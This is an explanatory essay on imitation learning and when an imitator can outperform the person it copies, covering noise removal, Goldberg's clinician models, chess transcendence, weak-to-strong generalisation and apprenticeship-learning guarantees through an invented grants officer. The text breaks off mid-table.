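# When a model imitating a person should do better than that person

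## Imitators, demonstrators and the ways a copy can be better

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a model, the imitator, learns how to act from records of a person, the demonstrator, acting. Engineers use it when it is easier to collect examples of a task than to define what doing it well means. Driving is a common example. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng observe that a driver balances several aims at once and that the exact trade-offs are hard to write down.

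Most work in the field aims at a faithful copy, and Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, write that imitators are not generally meant to outperform the experts they learn from. But a faithful copy repeats the person's mistakes. To leave them out, a designer must decide which parts of the person's behaviour are mistakes, and the person may disagree.

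### The grants officer

In an invented case, a grants officer at a charitable foundation reads applications from groups across a county, scores each out of 100 and funds those that score above 60. After ten years she hands the job to a model trained on her past decisions.

Her files contain some oddities. She once gave an application 58 and refused it, then gave the identical application 66 when it came back three weeks later. She adds up budgets by hand and gets the long ones wrong. She refuses one rowing club every year because she has confused it with another club and believes it has lost its charity registration. She gives the first application she reads each morning about five points more than she would give it after lunch. She also gives groups from her own town about eight extra points, which she would readily admit. An engineer who cares mainly about how many people each pound reaches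 might call that last habit a bias too.

An imitator could depart from her record in at least six ways, each of which rests on an assumption.

| Kind of improvement | What the officer does | What the imitator would do instead | What the designer assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing random error | Scores one file 58, then 66 | Give the same file the same score | Nothing relevant changed between the two readings |
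| Adding skill | Gets long budgets wrong | Add them correctly | She wants the true total |
| Correcting a false belief | Refuses the rowing club | Check the register | She refuses the club only because of its registration |
| Removing a systematic bias | Favours whatever she read first | Ignore the reading order | Reading order is no reason to fund anything |
| Changing values | Favours her own town | Treat all towns alike | Her loyalty to the town is an error |
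| Acting on reflection | Has never compared her town's needs with those of poorer places | Decide as she would after long thought | Some account of what good reflection is |

Random error is variation between identical cases that serves none of her aims, and averaging many readings removes most of it. The first-read bonus is a systematic error. It pushes in the same direction every morning, so averaging doesn't remove it. Wrong sums could be either kind of error, but a calculator corrects them without changing her purpose.

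The home-town bonus is the difficult case. In the data, eight points for a home-town group look just like five points for an early reading, because each is a steady bonus attached to some feature of the application. The scores don't show that one is a value and the other a mistake, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour alone can never distinguish the two. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) restates their result.

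### Policies, rewards and two ways of copying

A policy is a rule that gives, for every situation, what an agent does or how likely the agent is to do it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a mapping from states to probabilities over actions. The officer's policy might include funding an £8,000 playground in her home town nine times in ten, but it would not include her reasons.

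A reward function gives situations or actions a numerical score that represents what the agent is trying to achieve. In chess, the obvious one gives 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Nobody has written one down for the officer, but one guess is that a project earns a point for every 50 people it reaches, plus four if it is in her town, and loses a point for every £1,000 it costs. An £8,000 playground in her town that reaches 600 people would then score 12 + 4 − 8 = 8.

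The return is the total reward over a whole course of action. Suppose the officer has money left for one more grant this year. She can fund a project worth 4 in spring, or wait and fund one worth 7 in autumn. The returns are 4 and 0 + 7 = 7, so an agent that maximises return waits. Researchers often shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes the return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … If each step is half a year and γ is 0.5, the autumn grant counts for 0.5 × 7 = 3.5, so the agent funds the spring project instead. The imitator therefore also has to use the right γ, which represents the officer's impatience or the designer's guess at it.

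Behavioural cloning is the direct way to copy a policy. The designer uses each old file as a training example, with the application as the input and the officer's decision as the correct answer, and adjusts the model until its predictions differ as little as possible from her decisions. The model then takes the action it predicts. Given an application for a new £8,000 playground in her town, the clone predicts that she would fund it, and funds it. A textbook, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), describes the method as assuming that the expert acts optimally, whereas Rawat and Rust write that a decision rule can be learned from examples without any such assumption. The two statements apply to different stages, since predicting the officer's decisions requires only her records, while letting the clone hand out money assumes that those decisions were worth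 copying.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, which the imitator can then pursue by its own means. Suppose the officer picks a £12,000 project in her town over a £9,000 project elsewhere that reaches the same number of people, but picks the £9,000 project when the one in her town costs £15,000. If those choices reflect what she wants, she values a project being in her town at between £3,000 and £6,000. An imitator can use that value to judge applications unlike any in her files. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis contrast learning "how" an expert solves a task with learning "why" the expert behaves that way.

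Rawat and Rust describe how a team applied the method to 110 million Google Maps trips. The team inferred what travellers care about in a route, including traffic, distance, hills and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. However, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward function that gives zero to everything makes any set of decisions optimal. Each algorithm therefore needs a further rule for choosing among them.

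### Why a good copy keeps the mistakes

A clone that predicts the officer perfectly would refuse the rowing club. It would also add five points to the first file of the day if the records showed which file came first. If she funds a certain kind of borderline application on seven days out of ten, the best available prediction is 70%, and a clone that acts on those odds will be as inconsistent as she is. Training discourages any correction, because a model that funded the rowing club would predict her less accurately. In a post on what he calls the easy goal inference problem, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano writes that a perfectly accurate model leads "exactly to human mimicry and no farther". An imitator can do better than the person only by using a model of the person's mistakes to decide what to discard and, by implication, what to keep.

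Gaps in the records complicate this a little. If nobody wrote down the reading order, the clone cannot assign the five points to the right application, and the bias looks like extra scatter in her scores. Mistaking a deliberate change for scatter matters more. Rawat and Rust explain that economists often treat choices as random only from the observer's side, because the person is deliberately acting on something the observer does not know. If the officer visited the project between scoring it 58 and 66, for example, a designer who averages the two scores discards the reason for the change.

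Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem, even though it tries to infer the demonstrator's aims instead of copying her actions. Ng and Russell introduced the method in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and defined the task as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". According to Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, the usual algorithms have a critical flaw. They look for a reward function that makes the demonstrator appear near-optimal, so a poor demonstrator yields a poor imitator.

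For example, the officer has refused the rowing club ten times out of ten, and a reward function with a heavy penalty for funding that club explains every refusal. In that function, her false belief has become one of her aims. The imitator may even turn down a joint application from a properly registered school because the club is a partner. The officer never faced such a case, and she might well have approved it, since her only objection is to the club's paperwork.

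Most versions of the method allow for some error by assuming noisy rationality, which means that the person chooses better options more often, with odds that grow exponentially with the options' value. Shah and colleagues write the probability of an action a in situation s as proportional to e^Q(s,a), where Q(s,a) is the return the person can expect after taking it. Between a grant worth 2 and a grant worth 1, the odds are e² to e¹, about 2.7 to 1, so the officer picks the better grant 73% of the time. The same formula can be used in reverse to infer a gap of one point from a 73% record, and an imitator that maximises the inferred reward picks the better grant every time. This improves on a clone that copies her odds, provided her errors are random.

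It does not correct errors that consistently lean in one direction. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the noise-tolerant methods cope only with limited and occasional lapses. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, attribute the problem to the fitting itself, which tends to give higher reward to whatever the demonstrator does often, whether or not it is the best action.

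In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) simulate a diner who makes three trips through a neighbourhood, ending up twice at a doughnut shop and once at a vegetarian café. A model that allows only for random error infers that the diner prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. The researchers' own model also allows for temptation, meaning that a nearby treat can outweigh a better meal further on. From the same three trips, it gives a probability of 0.59 that the diner prefers the café. That is not far above even odds and rests on three observations, but the conclusion reversed purely because the researchers changed their assumption about how people go wrong.

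### Four meanings of "better"

Once an imitator departs from the record on purpose, resemblance to the demonstrator is no longer a good measure of its quality. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) shows that a learner can sometimes earn as much reward as the demonstrator even when no number of examples would let it match the demonstrator's behaviour. If two applications are equally good and there is money for only one, the imitator does just as well by picking the one the officer would have rejected. But judging whether the imitator did better than the officer requires a standard, and writers on imitation use at least four.

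Many technical results rely on an outside criterion, a test whose answer does not depend on what the demonstrator thinks, such as whether a diagnosis is correct. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model only on transcripts of chess games and found that it sometimes outplayed every player in the data. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) scored language models against a fixed body of facts, and counted a model as surpassing its simulated teachers only when its average score beat the best teacher's. The criterion is uncontroversial in chess because the players were trying to win, but for grants someone has to choose it, and the engineer chose people reached per pound.

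"Better" can also mean better at what the person is trying to do. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict every cigarette the person smokes and still fail to identify what they value. An assistant that kept buying the cigarettes would imitate the person accurately but serve them badly. By this standard, the officer's arithmetic counts as a mistake because she is trying to stay within a budget.

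The changes a person would endorse when shown them are often the ones that serve her purpose, but not always. The officer may deny that reading order affects her and reject the corrected scores, even though the correction serves her purpose. She might also accept a bad change because someone explained it well. Endorsement is still practical to use because a designer can ask the person for it.

The last standard is what an idealised version of the person, with full information and clear reasoning, would want. It could correct both the officer's stubbornness and her gullibility, but this idealised person does not exist and so cannot be consulted. Christiano doubts that there is any good answer to what a "perfect" human would do.

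All four standards probably agree about the rowing club. The fact can be checked in the register, getting it right serves her aims, she would accept the correction as soon as she saw the entry, and it is hard to see why a better-informed version of her would object. The standards disagree about her preference for her own town. Suppose £8,000 remains and two youth clubs have each asked for all of it. The club in her town would reach 300 young people, and the one at the far end of the county would reach 450. The officer funds the first. An imitator whose designer has deleted the home-town points funds the second, and reaches 50% more people per pound. But it does worse by her own goal, because under the reward function guessed at earlier the home-town club scores 6 + 4 − 8 = 2 and the distant one 9 − 8 = 1. She would also reverse the decision if she saw it. If she spent a year visiting every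 town in the county and thinking it over, she might side with the designer, or she might decide that looking after the place she knows is what her job is for, and we can't tell which from her ten years of files.

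## Removing a person's random errors

The smallest improvement an imitator can make is to give one answer where the person gives several, as the grants officer did when she scored the same application 58 and then 66. A designer can measure how often she does this with a repeat test, which puts old cases back in her pile, disguised just enough that she doesn't recognise them, and compares her answers. The test doesn't require knowing the right score, because if nothing relevant has changed, at least one of the two scores must be wrong.

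Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, turned this observation into a method for improving expert judgement. Clinicians rate the same case differently when they are bored, tired, ill or distracted, and he argued that this variation can only make them less accurate. A model that kept a clinician's way of weighing evidence but discarded the variation should therefore be more accurate than the clinician, even where there are no correct answers to learn from.

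### Goldberg's psychologists

To test the idea, Goldberg needed a task with known correct answers that were not used to build the model. Another psychologist, Paul Meehl, had collected test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics. Each profile gave a patient's scores on 11 scales of a personality questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory. All the patients had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis, an older term for milder disorders such as chronic anxiety. Meehl had also asked 29 clinical psychologists to rate every profile on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic.

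For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear model, a formula that multiplies each of the 11 scores by a fixed weight and adds the products. He chose the weights that made the formula's results match that psychologist's ratings as closely as possible. He did not use the diagnoses to fit the model, so the method was behavioural cloning with a very simple imitator.

He then scored the psychologists and their models on validity, the correlation between their ratings and the true diagnoses, where 0 is no better than guessing. The typical psychologist's validity was .28 and the typical model's was .31. Of the 29 models, 25 beat the psychologist they copied, and the other four lost by .01 or less. The gain was small, given that the best possible linear formula, fitted directly to the diagnoses, reached .46. But the task should have suited the humans. Meehl had picked it because clinicians believed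 that psychosis could be seen in patterns among the scales, which a weighted sum cannot capture.

Goldberg also worked out when a model of this kind will be more accurate than the psychologist it imitates. His analysis splits a psychologist's ratings into the part that the psychologist's formula predicts and a remainder. It splits the diagnoses the same way, using the formula that best predicts them from the 11 scores. Six quantities describe how the parts relate.

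| Symbol | What it measures | Typical psychologist | Average of all 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | Correlation between the two formulas' predictions | .68 | .72 |
| Rₑ | Correlation between the best formula and the diagnoses | .46 | .46 |
| Rₛ | Correlation between the psychologist's formula and the psychologist's ratings | .77 | .89 |
| C | Correlation between the two remainders | .08 | .13 |
| rₐ | Validity of the ratings | .28 | .35 |
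| rₘ | Validity of the formula fitted to the ratings | .31 | .33 |

With everything on a standard scale, a rating equals Rₛ times its formula part plus √(1 − Rₛ²) times its remainder, and a diagnosis splits in the same way using Rₑ. Correlating the two gives four terms. Two of them vanish, because fitting a linear formula by least squares leaves a remainder that is uncorrelated with any weighted sum of the scores. The other two terms give the psychologist's validity:

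rₐ = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

The model follows its own formula perfectly, so its Rₛ is 1 and the second term disappears, leaving rₘ = G·Rₑ. Subtracting one from the other gives the model's advantage:

rₘ − rₐ = G·Rₑ·(1 − Rₛ) − C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

The first term is the accuracy the psychologist loses by departing from the formula, and the second is the accuracy gained when those departures contain real insight, such as noticing a telling pattern among the scales. The model is more accurate than the psychologist when the loss is bigger than the gain. For the typical psychologist, the loss is .68 × .46 × .23 = .072 and the gain is .08 × .888 × .638 = .045, so the model should lead by about .027, close to the .028 that Goldberg reports. The psychologist would have been more accurate if C had been above about .13 instead of .08.

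The model discards everything in the person's judgments that the formula misses, which includes some valid judgment as well as random error. In one group of 181 patients, C was .19 and the typical psychologist beat the model by .20 to .13. Goldberg argued in the model's defence that a decade of research had shown simple formulas predicting judges about as well as the judges' own consistency allowed, which would mean that most of what the formula misses is random error.

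The last column of the table gives the results of his averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings and modelling the average. The averaged ratings had a validity of .35 and their model .33. Averaging had cancelled most of the scatter, which raised Rₛ from .77 to .89 and cut the loss to .72 × .46 × .11 = .036. What remained outside the formula was also more accurate than before, so discarding it lowered validity by more than before, .13 × .888 × .456 = .053. Averaging 29 people was better than modelling one of them, but it requires all 29 to read every file.

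A formula can look good just because it fits the cases used to build it, so Goldberg also tested his models on new cases. Models built from half the profiles still beat the psychologists in 86% of comparisons on the other half. The figure fell to 79% for models built from a seventh of the profiles and 72% for those built from a tenth (86 patients). In the hospital where the psychologists did best, models built from only 33 patients beat them in 62% of comparisons. A designer with a few dozen of the officer's files could expect only a slight advantage.

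In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes questioned whether the models had succeeded by recovering each psychologist's own policy. He and a colleague had generated 10,000 formulas with random weights, fixing in advance only whether each score counted for or against psychosis. On Goldberg's data, these formulas had an average validity of .30, compared with .31 for the models fitted to the psychologists. Weighting every score equally gave a validity of .34. In three of the four other studies that Dawes compared, random weights predicted better than the models of the judges.

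On this account, people remain useful because they know which facts to look at and which way each one points, but much of the gain came from applying any sensible formula consistently. That hardly matters in diagnosis, where the patient only needs the right answer, but it matters more for the officer. A formula with equal weights might choose effective projects while ignoring how much she cares about each consideration, and a test that measures only results would not show that the formula had stopped reflecting her priorities.

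### Outplaying every player in the data

Modern imitators copy many people at once and output probabilities instead of a single score. A chess model trained on human games assigns a probability to every possible next move, and the software picks a move at random according to those probabilities. Zhang and colleagues' model sometimes outplayed everyone it learned from, but they proved that a perfect imitator cannot do so if it plays moves with the probabilities it learned.

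Suppose several players supplied the data, each equally likely to have provided the move in any given position. A perfect imitator plays each move with the average of the players' probabilities for that move. Its expected reward is then the average of the players' expected rewards, which can't be higher than the best player's.

To beat the best player, the imitator has to favour its most likely moves. Engineers control this with a setting called temperature, written τ. In the paper's version, a move with learned probability q gets a weight of e^(q/τ), and the software draws moves in proportion to these weights. As τ approaches zero, the chance of drawing the most likely move approaches 100%.

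Suppose two players face the same position. Each finds the right move 40% of the time. Otherwise, one blunders with the rook and the other with the queen. Averaging the two players gives 40% to the right move and 30% to each blunder. An imitator that draws from these probabilities is right 40% of the time, just like the players. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises this to 90%, and lowering it to 0.01 raises it above 99.9%. The imitator improves even though each player usually gets the position wrong, because the right move is the only one they share.

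Removing random errors works like a majority vote. If three people are each right 70% of the time and err independently, the majority is right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784. With eleven people, it is right 92% of the time. But if they all get the same questions wrong, the majority is right 70% of the time however many people vote.

Zhang and colleagues trained their models on games from Lichess, a free chess website. They gave the models the moves and results but never the rules, and they excluded players above a chosen rating. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 each reached a rating of around 1500. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched a strong chess engine's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Its estimated chance of winning rose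 by only about two percentage points on average, mostly because of large gains in a few positions.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play better than they did. The researchers suggest that this is because its training data were less varied, and they measured less variety in those players' moves. They say that a player rated 1000 resembles a noisy version of one rated 1500, but that the same is not true of players rated 1500 and 2000. Stronger players presumably share more of their weaknesses, and a vote cannot remove weaknesses that the voters share. The researchers also stress that their result shows models removing errors and is not evidence that models find solutions beyond those of human experts.

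The method also works on one person, as long as the person's most common answer is right. If the officer funds a certain kind of good application seven times in ten, a low-temperature imitator funds it every time. But if she wrongly refuses another kind six times in ten, the imitator always refuses it, so its success rate on those applications is zero, compared with her 40%.

Abreu and colleagues call this route skill denoising and describe two others. They tested all three with simulated experts who each knew some facts about fictional people and places and held false beliefs about the rest. Denoising requires independent errors. When each expert knew only 20% of the facts but made different mistakes, a model trained on data from 100 experts answered over 80% of questions correctly.

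The second route, skill selection, can succeed even when non-experts share the same misconceptions. It requires people to write more about the subjects they know. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 30% of cryptography questions correctly, and a cryptographer does the reverse. Each averages 60%. If each writes 80% of the answers in their own field, an imitator that copies the mixture is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% of the time, even at ordinary temperature. If each writes half the answers in both fields, the imitator is right only 60% of the time. Zhang and colleagues' proof doesn't rule out this route, because it covers only the case where every player is equally likely to supply any answer.

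Skill generalisation covers questions that no expert could answer, so the model gains skill as well as losing errors. It has to combine a fact known to one person with a fact known to another. Their knowledge must share a structure, and the training data must contain enough examples of such combinations. This was the hardest route. The best basic model answered 34% of these questions, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. It answered over 60% when it could write out the intermediate step.

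### Learning from a weaker teacher

A related effect, called weak-to-strong generalisation, occurs with a single teacher. A more capable model learns from the answers of a less capable one and ends up more accurate than its teacher. Researchers study this partly as a model of people supervising systems that are better than they are. Burns and colleagues found in 2023 that the language model GPT-4, trained on the answers of the much weaker GPT-2, outperformed GPT-2, as Awano and Suzuki recount in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026).

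One explanation is that the strong model has already learned most of what it needs. The weak answers show which task to do, and training on them gets the model to use the relevant knowledge. Awano and Suzuki prove that this can happen in a simplified neural network. Burns and colleagues also found that they had to stop training early, or the strong model would start to learn the mistakes in the weak answers as well.

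Another explanation is that a student picks up only the errors it can represent, which Li and Cai (2026) show for a class of simple models in *Accuracy Is Not Value*. In one example, the teachers have an average squared error of 5 in each of two situations. The student's error is 3 when the student cannot represent the teachers' largest error, and 6 when it can. The student does not have to be the bigger model. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies students that have the same capacity as the teacher but too few examples to reproduce it completely.

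The size of the gain depends on the starting point. In *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026), a small teacher answered 52.6% of general-knowledge questions correctly. A much larger student scored 79.4% before training on the teacher's answers and 86.0% afterwards. Training on correct answers would have taken it to 87.0%. Trained only on the teacher's answers that a separate network classified as reliable, the student reached 87.1%.

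Many studies report the performance gap recovered, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) defines as the student's lead over the teacher divided by the lead it would have had after training on correct answers. By this measure, the student that learned from the unfiltered answers recovered (86.0 − 52.6) ÷ (87.0 − 52.6), or 97%. It recovered 87% if the gap is measured from the student's own untrained score instead of the teacher's score. In a different experiment, described in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, human researchers recovered 23% of the gap, and a team of AI agents then recovered 97%. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the agents' gain disappeared in production.

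None of this separates a teacher's errors from their values. A student leaves out whatever it cannot easily learn, and a fixed bonus for home-town groups is about as easy to learn as anything else in the officer's files, so the student will probably learn it too.

### When the variation is not an error

Three kinds of case cause trouble for the idea that variation is noise to be averaged away.

Suppose two clubs each need £8,000 to replace a roof, and the officer has money for only one. When this choice recurs, she funds the first club half the time and the second club the other half. Averaging her decisions would give each club £4,000, and neither could replace its roof. An imitator has to treat her behaviour as two separate good options. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) does this for robot movements by describing good behaviour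 as a distribution with several peaks, so that the imitator can aim for one peak instead of a point between them.

Low temperature avoids the useless split, but it may create another problem. If the officer has chosen the first club 51% of the time, the imitator will fund it every time. Yet she might have been taking turns, or tossing a coin because both clubs had an equal claim. Her answers would then fail the repeat test, even though the variation served one of her aims, fairness. So when answers fail the test, someone still has to check whether the variation had a purpose before treating it as random error.

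When answers share an error, they agree but are wrong, and averaging them does not remove the error. If a score contains a fixed error b and random scatter of size s, the expected squared error of an average of n readings is b² + s²/n. With a fixed error of 5 points and a scatter of 8, one reading gives 25 + 64 = 89, sixteen readings give 25 + 4 = 29, and no number of readings brings it below 25. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning by Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that a model of several judges will repeat any misconception the judges share.

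Li and Cai show that comparing supervisors' judgments reveals how their errors differ but not the error they share. If every reader at the foundation scores applications five points too high, their scores are identical to those accurate readers would give to applications that were five points better. To find the shared error, someone has to check at least a few cases against answers known to be right. A later section considers what could count as such a check.

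The third case is a minority with different values. Suppose five readers vote on each application, and one always supports remote villages that the other four would refuse. An ordinary imitator of the whole panel would fund such villages one time in five, but a low-temperature imitator would never fund them, because the operation that removes random errors would also remove the fifth reader's values.

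More sophisticated methods can do this too. Beliaev and colleagues' method estimates each demonstrator's expertise in each situation and gives the better ones more influence. It beat competing methods in 21 of 23 tests, and the resulting policy can outperform the best demonstrator. For choices between separate actions, it assumes that a demonstrator with expertise ρ follows the best policy with probability ρ and otherwise picks an action at random. It therefore cannot represent someone who is competently pursuing a different goal, and would treat the fifth reader as a poor judge of remote villages.

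The repeat test can protect her if the designer applies it to each person separately. She gives the same answer whenever the same village applies, so her votes are not random error by the definition used here. They look random only when mixed with other people's. An imitator can average each reader's repeated answers without assuming that the readers want the same thing. Averaging across readers requires that assumption, which is reasonable for chess players trying to win but much less so for people dividing up charitable funds.

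### Noise or a change of mind

Even one person's answers may differ because the person has changed. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants saw eight facts about each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past drinking and past violent crimes. The researchers analysed the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three of five sessions, spread over up to two weeks. Each session contained 60 choices. The same six appeared twice in every session, with the patients and facts reordered so that people would not recognise them.

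On average, participants changed their answers to a repeated case about 6 to 20% of the time. They changed more often when some facts favored one answer and some favored the other, and people who took more facts into account were less consistent. The researchers conclude that the changes were not just random noise, because they depended on how hard a person found the case and how that person made the decision.

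To see whether people were also changing how they decided, the researchers used a method close to Goldberg's. They fitted a separate simple model to each participant's answers in each session, then checked how often the models from different sessions agreed. Agreement fell only modestly as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −.12).

The participants fell into four groups. In the group that best fits Goldberg's picture, 55 people gave varying answers while their models stayed fairly steady, as if these people were applying a stable policy inconsistently. For another 153 people, both the answers and the models were unsteady, and the weight they gave to different facts shifted considerably from session to session. The remaining 196 gave steadier answers and relied increasingly on the fact they considered most important. The models were also steady for 147 of them, but not for the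 other 49.

That drift towards simpler decisions has two possible explanations. Participants may have been getting tired and taking shortcuts, in which case an imitator should learn from their earlier, more careful answers. Or they may have been working out what they cared about, in which case it should learn from the later ones. Keswani and colleagues cannot tell which it was, and regard this as a basic limit of learning from choices alone. They recommend asking people for their reasons.

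The order of a person's answers can help distinguish a change of mind from random error, but it doesn't settle the question. Someone who chooses patient A six times and then patient B four times has probably changed in some way, whereas the same choices in no particular order suggest that the person finds the decision close. The researchers' measure of consistency, the share of answers that match the person's usual one, is 0.6 in both cases. An imitator trained only on that share would treat a change of mind as noise. Even when the order is known, tiredness that builds up over two weeks could produce the first pattern as easily as reflection could.

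These changes also made people harder to imitate. When one type of model was trained separately on each person, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the group that was unsteady in both respects than for the group steady in both. For the unsteady group, models trained on a single session usually became less accurate over time. A single model trained on everybody's answers made more errors in all four groups than the individual models did. The pooled model was a different kind of model, so pooling may not be the only cause, but the result fits the worry about minority values.

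The study used hypothetical cases, lay participants and a period of two weeks. The officer's files cover ten years, which leaves far more time for her views to change. Her average bonus for groups from her own town is eight points. She might have given eight points all along, with some scatter, or twelve points for the first five years and four since, after she got to know the rest of the county. In the second case, an imitator that averages her decisions to remove the noise will give home-town groups a bonus she has never given.

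## Pursuing the same goal with more skill

An imitator can keep the person's goal and pursue it more skilfully, by acting faster, moving more steadily or planning further ahead. This takes more than removing random error, because even a perfectly consistent person can be unskilled. Suppose that every year the grants officer faces the earlier choice between a project worth 4 points in spring and one worth 7 in autumn, and she always funds the spring one. She would pass any repeat test, and averaging her decisions would still select the spring project. An imitator that saves the money for the autumn project does better, as long as she doesn't mind waiting.

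That calculation uses her reward function, which designers rarely have. In a video game, designers can use the score instead. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, train an agent that follows an expert where this helps and otherwise learns from the task's own rewards. Its returns were up to 130% higher than those of a standard algorithm that learned without the expert. They assume that the expert and the agent have the same objectives, so a higher score is better for both. A foundation has no score, but the designer may still know that reaching more people is good and spending more money is bad.

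### Knowing the direction but not the weights

Syed and Schapire showed in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007) that this partial knowledge is enough for a guarantee. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of a situation, such as a car's speed. The designer lists the features and defines each one so that more of it never lowers the reward. The weights, w, are unknown, but none is negative and they add up to 1. If μ(π) lists the expected discounted total of each feature under a policy π, the policy's expected return is w·μ(π), the weighted sum of those totals.

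Abbeel and Ng had already used features in this way in 2004. Their algorithm finds a policy with the same feature totals as the demonstrator, so the two returns are equal whatever the weights are. Syed and Schapire point out that this also guarantees the imitator will be almost as bad as the demonstrator.

They turn the problem into a game. The imitator picks a policy, and an imaginary opponent picks the weights that make it look worst next to the demonstrator, E. The best lead that the imitator can guarantee is

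v* = max over π of min over w of (w·μ(π) − w·μ(E))

Suppose a courier cares about delivering parcels on time and unbroken, but how much weight each goal gets is unknown. Each day, routine A delivers four more parcels on time than the courier does but breaks two more, while routine B delivers two fewer on time but breaks four fewer. If punctuality has weight w and avoiding breakage has weight 1 − w, routine A's lead over the courier is 4w − 2(1 − w) = 6w − 2, which is negative when w is below a third. Routine B's lead is 4(1 − w) − 2w = 4 − 6w, which is negative when w is above two thirds. An imitator that tosses a coin each morning to choose between the routines averages one more parcel on time and one fewer broken than the courier, so its average lead is 1 whatever the weights are.

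The guaranteed lead v* is never negative. John von Neumann proved that the result of a game of this type is the same whichever side commits first, provided players may mix their options at random. We can therefore suppose the opponent fixes the weights first. The imitator can then choose the best policy for those weights, which does at least as well as any demonstrator.

To find the right mixture, the algorithm starts with equal weights on the features and computes the best policy for them. It then shifts weight away from the features on which that policy most outdid the demonstrator, computes the best policy for the new weights, and repeats. The final imitator picks one of these policies at random and uses it throughout. With enough demonstrations and rounds, its return is very likely to be at least the demonstrator's plus v*, minus a small error.

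Syed and Schapire tested this in a simulated car on a three-lane motorway, with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One demonstrator drove at top speed and hit other cars 1.1 times a second. Abbeel and Ng's method copied both habits, while Syed and Schapire's kept the speed and cut collisions to 0.5 a second. Another demonstrator drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. Syed and Schapire's method learned from this to drive at medium speed without hitting cars or leaving the road.

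In the second result, the good driving came from the designer's list of features, not from pursuing the driver's goal with more skill. When the researchers ran the algorithm with no demonstrator, it also produced a car that drove at medium speed without accidents. The driver's weight on avoiding collisions was negative, so the imitator failed completely by that driver's own standards, and the guarantee doesn't apply.

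A designer who doesn't know whether a feature is good or bad can list it twice, once as it is and once with its sign reversed. Any change in the feature then counts as a loss under some weights. Syed and Schapire note that doing this for every feature reduces v* to zero, and the imitator mimics the demonstrator. Doubling even one feature removes the guaranteed lead, since the opponent can put all the weight on it, but the imitator can still match the demonstrator on that feature and do better on the others.

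### Beating what was good enough

An imitator that beats the demonstrator's average may still fall short of what the person insisted on in a particular case, such as driving slowly on an icy day. Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, therefore compare the imitator with each demonstration separately. They start from Herbert Simon's theory that people facing hard decisions satisfice, settling for something good enough instead of looking for the best. On this view, a demonstration shows what the person found acceptable. For example, a novice who lands a simulated spacecraft slowly and jerkily, but without crashing, may be satisfied with the landing.

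In their definition, an aspiration consists of weights w and a threshold ν. A course of action x meets the aspiration if its weighted cost is below the threshold:

w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … < ν

Each f measures something a person may want to keep small, such as the distance from the landing pad. A person can have several aspirations at once, and these may change with practice, tiredness or the weather. The designer doesn't try to learn them, and assumes only that no weight is negative and that the person's demonstration, d, was acceptable.

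Training relies on a measure called subdominance, from Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization*, who wanted behaviour "unambiguously better" than every demonstration. For each cost k, it is

max(0, αₖ(fₖ(x) − fₖ(d)) + 1)

and the total adds these up over all the costs. The number 1/αₖ is a margin, and the total is zero only if the imitator beats the demonstration on every cost by at least the margin.

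Zero total subdominance guarantees acceptability because it means that fₖ(x) ≤ fₖ(d) for every cost. Multiplying each inequality by a nonnegative weight and adding them up gives w·f(x) ≤ w·f(d). The person accepted d, so w·f(d) < ν, and therefore w·f(x) < ν. This holds for every aspiration the person had about the whole course of action, whatever the weights and thresholds.

In an invented example, a novice lands 6 metres from the pad with 4 units of spin. Both margins are 1. The novice cares nine times as much about spin as about distance and accepts any landing with a weighted total below 45, but the designer doesn't know this.

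| Landing | Distance | Spin | Subdominance | Cost to the novice |
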